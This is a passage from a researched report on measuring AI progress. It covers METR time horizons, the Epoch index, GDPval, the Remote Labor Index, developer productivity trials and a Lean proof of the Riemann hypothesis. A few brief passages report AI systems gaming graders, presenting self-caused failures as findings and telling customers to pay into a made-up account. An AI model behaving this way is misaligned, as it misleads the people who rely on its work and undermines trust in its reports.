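Such errors change the trend only if they are proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's calculation while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts, which the original calculation left out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, since the people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished.

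ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could still bias the trend. These people would finish faster, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports. The estimated times could also be too long. If they were all double the true times, the length of tasks that agents can complete would still have grown from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to at least 160 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is 5.5 doublings instead of 6.5, so the growth would be somewhat slower but still very fast.

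Who counts as a skilled person matters more. Kwa and colleagues also tested agents on a few of METR's own programming jobs, which took outside contractors 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The models' horizons agreed with the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for Opus 4.5, its horizon of 320 minutes in contractor time would be 18 to 64 minutes in maintainer time. A company that wants to replace an experienced employee should therefore expect much less than the chart suggests. The contractor is probably the better comparison for a stranger trying to break into an unfamiliar system.

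### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

Soon after the chart appeared, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis responded in *The latest AI scaling graph*. They praised the care that went into METR's tasks but called the premise flawed, because the time people need for a task does not measure how hard it is for a machine. A pocket calculator, for example, can do a multiplication that takes a person ten minutes on paper, but that does not give it a ten-minute time horizon for office work. Marcus and Davis also rejected a forecast that AI would soon do a reasonable job on most messy tasks of more than an hour, since models still had trouble with the letters in "strawberry", which take a person seconds.

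Such examples prove that human time can't predict a model's success on every task. But METR only needs models to succeed less often on longer tasks within its suite. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined whether they do, using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Fithian estimated the relation between difficulty and human time from the data, rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

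METR's assumption was nearly right for most task lengths. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, the curve was almost flat, so a task that took people half an hour was hardly more difficult for the models than one that took a few minutes. Improving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

About three of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 lie between 3.5 and 30 minutes, a range where human time does not track difficulty. The speed of growth up to late 2024 may therefore be largely an effect of measuring tasks by human time. The later growth is not affected, because it lies in a range where human time does track difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already at 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling about every 3.7 months.

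Marcus and Davis also objected to the 50% standard. Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. METR also reports 80% horizons, which Kwa and colleagues found were about five times shorter than 50% horizons but grew at a similar rate. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was more than ten times shorter. The choice of standard therefore affects the length of the horizon much more than its growth rate, although an individual model can have a longer 50% horizon than earlier models without being more dependable on short tasks.

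### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Growth that looks exponential may be the first half of an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which rises quickly and then levels off. In early 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that a sigmoid fits METR's data as well as an exponential does. This is hard to refute from the data alone, because the two curves are almost identical at first. A sigmoid with ceiling *L* grows at the rate

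*r*(1 − *x*/*L*)

where *x* is the present level and *r* is the initial rate. While *x* is a hundredth of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than exponential, which no one could detect in measurements as noisy as METR's.

But the rate falls to half its original value by the time *x* reaches half of *L*, so the doubling time should be about twice as long by then. The measurements since early 2026 show no such lengthening. A ceiling near the level of early 2026 is therefore unlikely, but a ceiling at, say, several months of human work is entirely possible. The chart doesn't show how high such a ceiling would be, so it also can't establish that the trend will continue for another five years.

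*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay by Gregory Lewis, questions whether it means anything to call this growth "exponential". Lewis argues, in effect, that a degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, while no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size. He is right that the shape of the curve depends on the unit. But whatever the unit, the models stay in the same order, and agents now complete tasks of several hours that they used to fail. Their success on these tasks is enough to count against skeptics who said that agents could not work alone for long.

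### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and everything the agent needs, and a program scores the result. Witkin lists further differences from real work that METR acknowledges. The agent does not have to deal with other agents, it can use most resources freely, and few mistakes have lasting consequences. Lee points out that in a company it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether somebody did it well.

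Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their success on the messier half rose about as fast as on the cleaner half, with no sign of a plateau. The test is limited, though, because even METR's messiest tasks are scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues do not rule out much slower growth on the work that makes up a software engineer's job.

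Automated tests can also overstate what agents can do. In a March 2026 study, METR found that maintainers would not merge about half of the changes by recent agents that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. A horizon based on the maintainers' judgment would be shorter at a given date than one based on the tests, but this difference doesn't show how quickly the horizon is growing.

The most direct comparison uses tasks from people's jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on these tasks are much shorter than METR's and are growing more slowly.

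### Time horizons in other fields

In July 2025 METR applied its method to nine benchmarks from several fields, using recorded human times where they existed and estimates elsewhere. On science questions, mathematics contests and programming contests, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes. These horizons were doubling every two to six months, so the rapid growth was not limited to the original software tasks.

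On the computer-use benchmarks OSWorld and WebArena, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, that gap amounts to a delay of about two years. The horizon for self-driving cars, which METR estimated using data on Tesla's system, grew much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

Later results fit the idea that agents' progress on computer use follows their progress on software after a delay. Agents have since nearly saturated the original OSWorld, but the gap was still large in mid-2026. The longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was then at least 16 hours, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed to fully complete most of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that take a person under 45 minutes.

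Kwa's note also concludes from the comparison that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, so there is no single length of task that "AI" can complete. METR's headline number describes self-contained software and research work with checkable results, and using it as a measure of general autonomy is a mistake. Second Thoughts made this point about the first version of the chart, and it still holds. Second Thoughts also said that the trend counted against the most aggressive forecasts of AGI, but that argument is now much weaker because growth turned out to be about twice as fast as the trend it relied on.

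The evidence is mixed on the skeptics' reply that progress is narrow. They are right that ability is very uneven. But if progress came only from training on code and mathematics, computer use should have stayed far behind. Instead, it grew at a similar rate from a lower start. The reply fits driving better, and it may also fit work that depends on judgment, where METR has found improvement but has not measured its rate.

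### Epoch AI's capabilities index

A second long-run measure doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale, which is possible because some models have been tested on more than one benchmark. If a group of models scores around 90% on one test and 20% on another, the second test is harder, and a new model tested only on the second can still be placed relative to the rest. The calculation gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, choosing the numbers that best reproduce the known scores. METR's formula instead uses human time as the difficulty.

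The result is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its units are arbitrary, with GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-5 at 150. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures of capability, starting around when reasoning models appeared in 2024. Since then the best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. This agrees with METR's finding that growth sped up, and METR's problems with human testers cannot have caused Epoch AI's result. But the two measures are not fully independent, because both rely on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped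 up as much.

The index does not clearly show further acceleration in 2026, since the 16-point rise from GPT-5 to Astra took 13 months, about the usual pace. But METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in a separate study, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on the company's own index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That figure includes unreleased models, which may explain part of the difference. METR cautioned that this index, too, measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

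A single number also doesn't show how models differ between fields. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, but its 164 on software engineering was behind Fable 5.1's 167. A model that ranks high on the index may also still be unable to do a job. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of the six, including the two that led the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

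## Work outside software

A program can test a bug fix in seconds, but no program can reliably decide whether a legal memo is sound or whether a client should pay for an animated advertisement. Much office work is similarly hard to check. If progress is narrow, as skeptics reply, agents should improve slowly at such work. METR's few tasks that call for judgment are one test of this prediction. In larger tests, professionals compare agents' work with work that people were paid to do.

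### Training without an automatic check

Reinforcement learning needs a reward that is quick to produce, because a model makes a huge number of attempts, and correct, because training strengthens whatever earns the reward. Expert judgment is slow. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared pieces of office work, and each comparison took over an hour on average. At that rate, 100,000 judgments would keep about 50 people busy for a year.

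One way around this is to have a second model grade the work against a written rubric. For a memo on whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, the rubric might give a point each for stating the right legal definition and for applying it to the leaked files. This is reasonable where quality can be judged from a list of facts, but it works less well for design. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tried detailed rubrics for freelance projects and abandoned them, because work could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards.

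The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a more elaborate grader for the same projects, an AI agent that opens the files in real applications and decides whether a client would accept them. The center adjusted the grader's strictness until it accepted about 3% of older models' work, as human judges had. The same grader then accepted far too much work from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. At best, about a third of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted were good enough for a client, so training on its verdicts would mostly reward work that clients reject.

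One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an automated judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to notice this, and current agents can't reliably operate the software for doing so. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it may be more useful for telling a better attempt from a worse one, which is often all that training needs. But training would also reinforce any trick that fools the judge.

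Developers can also collect experts' choices between pairs of deliverables and train a grading model to predict them. OpenAI's grader for GDPval agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The grader is therefore almost as good as another expert, but experts disagree so often that a single verdict is weak evidence. Averaging many verdicts removes random disagreement but not biases the experts share, such as a preference for neat formatting.

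Models may not need a separate reward for every kind of work if habits learned on checkable tasks are useful elsewhere. Checking one's own work is the obvious candidate. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to check its results and view its files as images before submitting them. The share of runs in which it viewed them rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of presentations with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Experts' preference for its work rose by five percentage points. The Center for AI Safety got better freelance work by adding a second agent that criticized each deliverable as a demanding client would. These results show that checking helps with slides and floor plans, but because people supplied the habit through instructions or the scaffold, it remains unclear whether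 a model trained on code would start checking such work unprompted.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task requires a single deliverable, such as a price quote for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim, and takes a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts compared a model's work with a professional's, both unlabeled, though Grok's work was sometimes identifiable because it included the name "Grok". Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with experts rating its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons.

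The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already done for clients. One project is to make a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, and another is to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The projects took people 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's. Manus, the best agent at the October 2025 launch, passed on 2.5%, or about six projects.

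Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when evaluators reject almost everything.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the two tests in February 2026, and the gap was still there:

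| Date | GDPval, as good or better | Remote Labor Index, accepted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| July 2026 | – | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The scoring rules don't explain the gap, since both tests give credit for work that is only as good as the professional's. Project length doesn't seem to explain it either, because agents did no worse on the longer freelance projects than on the shorter ones.

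The kind of work matters more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which agents deliver as text or Office files. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that evaluators could judge in a web viewer, so design, video and 3D modeling are common. This rule excludes back-end programming, the part of a website that users don't see, and with it some of the work that models do best. Neither test is a fair sample of remote work, so neither percentage measures how much of it agents can do.

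The agents also had little time and poor tools for the freelance projects. In the first tests, they had one hour and little professional software installed, and their Linux computers couldn't run Photoshop. Brand and Burnham suspected that these limits hid some of the models' ability. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% when it later had much more time and more software.

Like METR's tasks, GDPval's tasks come with everything the model needs to know, which makes them easier than a real job. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of this context. A score of 74% therefore doesn't mean that a model can do three quarters of anyone's job.

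### Freelance projects in 2026

The number of freelance projects that the best agent could complete rose about sixfold in nine months. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that American export controls interrupted Fable 5's test, so its initial score of 16.1% covered only 218 of the 240 projects. The score would still have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22.

Better scaffolding accounts for some of the rise. By July, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and the second agent as critic. But Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both ran in Claude Code with this setup, and Fable 5 had a pass rate of 15.8%, against 8.3% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project instead of $50, mainly because its tokens cost more. The model probably accounts for most of the difference in pass rates. Some of that difference may come from better programming, since an agent can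 build a web page or a 3D model by writing code.

The rise is evidence against the claim that AI improves only at tasks that can be checked automatically, because the best score grew quickly even though most of these projects can't be checked that way. Scores are still low, with Fable 5 failing on five out of six projects. The Center for AI Safety shows three of Fable 5's deliverables as examples and says no client would accept any of them. One is an engagement ring with crudely rounded prongs.

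The center also tried to calculate time horizons, but the method fit badly because agents' success rates didn't fall as tasks took people longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's horizons already differed greatly between fields, and a horizon isn't a useful measure for this mix of work.

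### Office work that needs judgment

APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, contains 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Each takes an expert about two hours. The agent works among many files, including duplicates and documents about unrelated clients, so it has to decide which ones matter. A language model grades the answers against a rubric. In February 2026 the best score was 30%, by Opus 4.6. Mercor had revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so the success rate on ordinary work of this kind may be higher. Brand and Burnham also think a plain coding agent might do better than the official scaffold, which burdens the model with 79 tools.

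*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested whether AI improves in sudden jumps on small groups of tasks or gradually on many at once. It collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks from a US government list of what people do at work. The improvement was mainly gradual and broad, which doesn't fit well with the view that the gains are confined to code and mathematics. But the study covers only text tasks that language models could plausibly do, so it provides little evidence about the rest of a job.

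Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on its staff's work before it tested their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two earlier models met 65% of the requirements an employee would have to meet, but that every task would still have gone back for revision. Both models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that calls for judgment, as the skeptics would expect. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on text so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 put far too much information into a graphic, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style.

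The 65% excludes one task, making a basic chart, which Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. Epoch has now partly automated that step. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average will understate the models' progress.

Running a business takes months, rather than the hours needed for a single deliverable, and early mistakes can hurt later results. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It found suppliers and answered customers, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to people who asked for them, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Later that year, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money, although employees could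 still talk them into bad deals. Because the models and tools changed together, the trial doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

### Mathematics

Programs can check many results in mathematics. If automatic checking drives progress, mathematics should have advanced faster than office work, and it has. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems with answers that a program can verify. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

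Models have also begun working on unsolved problems. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* notes that confirming the results could take some time. Until mathematicians confirm them, the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of what the model achieved.

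The status of the most famous result is clearer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all have real part ½, which would tell mathematicians a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge did not publish a version that a person could read.

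Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, so other people had to check that the statement was really the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the expert-reviewed version in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Several separate programs then checked the proof itself. Formal proofs show that two of these programs can't accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

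Official recognition will take longer. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. James Maynard of Oxford told The New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the result. The verified proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions, but not every proposed generalization.

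Claude's share of the work is harder to establish. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports Alpöge's account, in which he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One of that proof's techniques fails for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and Alpöge credits it with the crucial steps. He admits that he isn't yet expert in those parts and that his description of them "might make zero sense". The account comes from one employee of the company that makes Claude, although his admission makes it more believable.

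Kambhampati describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval", which doesn't fit this case well. Claude may have drawn on many known techniques, but there was no proof for it to retrieve. The result doesn't show that Claude could have done it alone, since an expert chose the problem and the approach. It is also only one success, and nobody has published a count of failed attempts on other problems.

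The project also shows how much ability can differ between checkable and uncheckable work. A machine-generated draft in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge considered it unreadable. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to the newsletter thezvi. Lean can check whether a shorter proof is still valid, but not whether anyone will understand an explanation. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has drafted an explanation for his colleagues, and Alpöge says he means to "write it properly" himself.

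### Hard problems and unclear requests

Some early users of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, describe a similar split. These users chose to comment, so their opinions show what bothers users but not how often it happens. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected many of the comments in thezvi, thinks the model is very intelligent but very unwise. In his view, it solves extremely hard problems but struggles badly to work out what the user wanted.

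One user had worked on a mathematics project with Claude Opus 5.5 for two months before Astra finished it. Every, a company with 30 staff, tested Astra on its own work. Nobody there who tried Astra switched back to it, and testers complained that it stopped too soon when asked to build a whole program. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Astra's capability extraordinary but conceded that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

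Mowshowitz also has the impression that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. One would expect this failure from training on imperfect graders, but he can't see how OpenAI trained the model, and a user's impression is weak evidence of the cause.

Google's Gemini Neon, a rival model, drew different comments that month. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who had asked Gemini models to run an experiment on fiction writing, found that they picked out the results worth her attention and sometimes suggested ideas she hadn't thought of. Jeremy Howard, who in 2023 had said that planning was what language models lacked, called Neon "really good at teaching" and unique among the leading models in this respect. If Piper and Howard are right, Astra's trouble with vague requests may come from how OpenAI trained it rather than from a limit of all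 current methods.

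## Experiments with working developers

Users' impressions of a model, such as the complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra, are weak evidence of how much it helps them, partly because people judge their own speed poorly. A randomized trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide which tasks a person does with AI. In 2025 METR ran the best-known trial of this kind, with programmers working on their own projects.

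### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 16 developers listed bugs they wanted to fix and features they wanted to add. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they chose their own tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

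The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning for forecasts. They were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The simplest estimate divides the average time with AI by the average time without it, which gives a slowdown of 34%. But the coin flips happened to assign AI to slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, which in simplified form is

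log(time) = *a* + *b* · AI + *c* · log(forecast)

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The number *b* then compares tasks that had the same forecast, and the change in time is e<sup>*b*</sup> − 1. A slowdown of 19% corresponds to a *b* of about 0.17. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been trivial or severe, but a saving as large as the developers expected is very unlikely.

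Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some support for five. The tools were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. They also reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Their excessive optimism about AI may have led them to use it where it didn't help.

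The result therefore applies to experts working on mature code they know well, using the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues consider it compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. It also fits METR's earlier finding that contractors took far longer than maintainers on the same jobs, since a tool that saves a contractor hours may save a maintainer nothing. The trial supports the skeptics' reply about brittleness, but it measured how well AI helps a person rather than how long an agent can work alone.

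### Trials that found a speedup

Earlier trials had mostly found that AI made programmers faster. In a trial by Peng and colleagues, programmers with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, wrote a simple web server 56% faster. Becker and colleagues object that few programmers do work like this, and that the training data probably contain many such servers. Paradis and colleagues found a speedup of 21%, also on an artificial task.

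*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes three larger field experiments by Cui and colleagues, in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks in their ordinary work when they had AI. Less experienced developers gained more, which is consistent with METR's explanation of its own result. But developers can also raise their task count by splitting one job into two. METR prevented this by having developers define the tasks before the coin flip.

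Researchers measure productivity in so many ways that averaging their results would not mean much. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures in the literature and concluded that the evidence does not yet support simple claims that hold in every setting.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026:

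| Group | Change in working time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the new intervals include zero. METR also considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made such refusals more common.

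Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total time for all ten from 38 hours to 19.1, or by about half. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial measures a saving of only 5%. Because this kind of selection makes AI look less useful than it is, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup.

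Some developers also left tasks unfinished after learning they could not use AI. If they gave up on the slowest ones, work without AI looked faster than it was, which would bias the result in the same direction. The effect of running several agents at once is less clear. A developer who starts an agent and works on something else may report the whole waiting time or only the minutes spent supervising, and reporting the whole wait makes AI look slower.

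*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the data to estimate how large the bias might be. It gives an overall speedup of about 6% before any correction and 20% after adding back the kinds of tasks and developers that were probably missing. The 20% figure uses assumptions chosen to favor a high speedup, so it is a possible scenario rather than a best guess.

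METR believes that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year before, and bases this largely on interviews with them. The claim is plausible, and the change among the returning developers also suggests it, but the trial can't show how large the improvement was.

Giving everyone AI and varying only the model avoids the problem of refusals. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a pilot that gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This suggests that newer models help people more, at least on a task with a clear numerical goal. The pilot used only one task, and it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

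### Code that passes but isn't ready

One possible reason for the slowdown in the first trial is that code can pass its tests and still need a lot of work. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR tested this on 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks alone in a simple scaffold, and METR then ran the tests that the original programmers had written. The agent passed 38% of the time, excluding several runs in which it had found the human solution on GitHub.

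METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes, four of which had passed the tests. None was fit to merge. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar rules. One had an error in its main function that the tests had missed.

The reviewers estimated that the passing changes would take 26 minutes each to repair, about a third of the average of 1.3 hours that people had spent on each task. The estimate is rough, and the reviewers could compare the changes with the finished human version. A developer who has to write instructions, wait, and work out what is wrong without that version could easily lose the time the agent saved.

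### What maintainers would accept

The sample in that study was tiny, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified for a larger study, published in March. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged years earlier.

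The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though all of them had been accepted before. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest score one could expect and divided the models' scores by it.

Suppose a model's changes pass the tests on 54 of 100 issues, and the maintainers would merge 20 of them. Counting only those 20 lowers its score from 54% to 20%. Dividing by 0.68 raises it to about 29%, slightly more than half the original score. The 25-point gap between 54% and 29% is close to the study's average of 24.

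The correction is uncertain because it depends on only 47 changes. With so small a sample, the true acceptance rate for human changes could be between about 55% and 81%, so the 29% in the example could be between 25% and 36%, which is still well below 54%. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a change if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' scores were still about half their test scores, so fussiness about final details doesn't fully explain the gap.

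The maintainers rejected changes for poor code quality, for breaking other parts of the project and for failing to fix the reported problem. Poor quality includes wordy code and disregard for the project's conventions, which matter a great deal to someone who will maintain the code for years but much less to someone who wants an agent to break into a computer. Rejections for poor quality are therefore weaker evidence that agents aren't dangerous than that they aren't useful. A change that doesn't fix the problem is a failure for either purpose.

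The comparison was partly unfair to the models because they had a single attempt, while human programmers usually get comments and revise their work. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. But METR also made the test easier by telling the maintainers not to reject changes for lacking tests, the most common fault in the earlier study.

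### Does the gap close?

The gap between passing tests and being fit to merge did not clearly shrink with newer models. It grew by 9.6 percentage points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. The growth was smaller and not statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. On one of the three projects, the gap shrank.

A gap can also grow in points while staying the same in proportion. If maintainers would merge half of all passing changes, a model that passes 40% of the tests has a gap of 20 points and one that passes 80% has a gap of 40. Out of about 95 issues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a passing change for 30 and Sonnet 4.5, some 15 months later, for 63, a rise of roughly 28 points a year. If slightly more than half of the passing changes were always fit to merge, the gap would grow by about 12 or 13 points a year, which is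 well within the error of METR's estimate. The data are therefore compatible with mergeable code improving proportionally as fast as test results.

METR also calculated time horizons by both standards:

| Model | 50% horizon, tests | 50% horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
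| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The tests clearly overstate the horizon, but the maintainers' column is too erratic to show a trend. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate. The reasons for rejection show a clearer improvement. Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and many of its new failures were only in code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, which suggests that developers can improve it separately from test scores.

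All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody has repeated the study with the much stronger models of 2026. Naam puts the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks at about 16 minutes, 33 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies. But the benchmark figure is an extrapolation from Epoch AI's index. His figures are good evidence that a large gap remains, but weaker evidence for his claim that it is growing.

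### What usage figures would have missed

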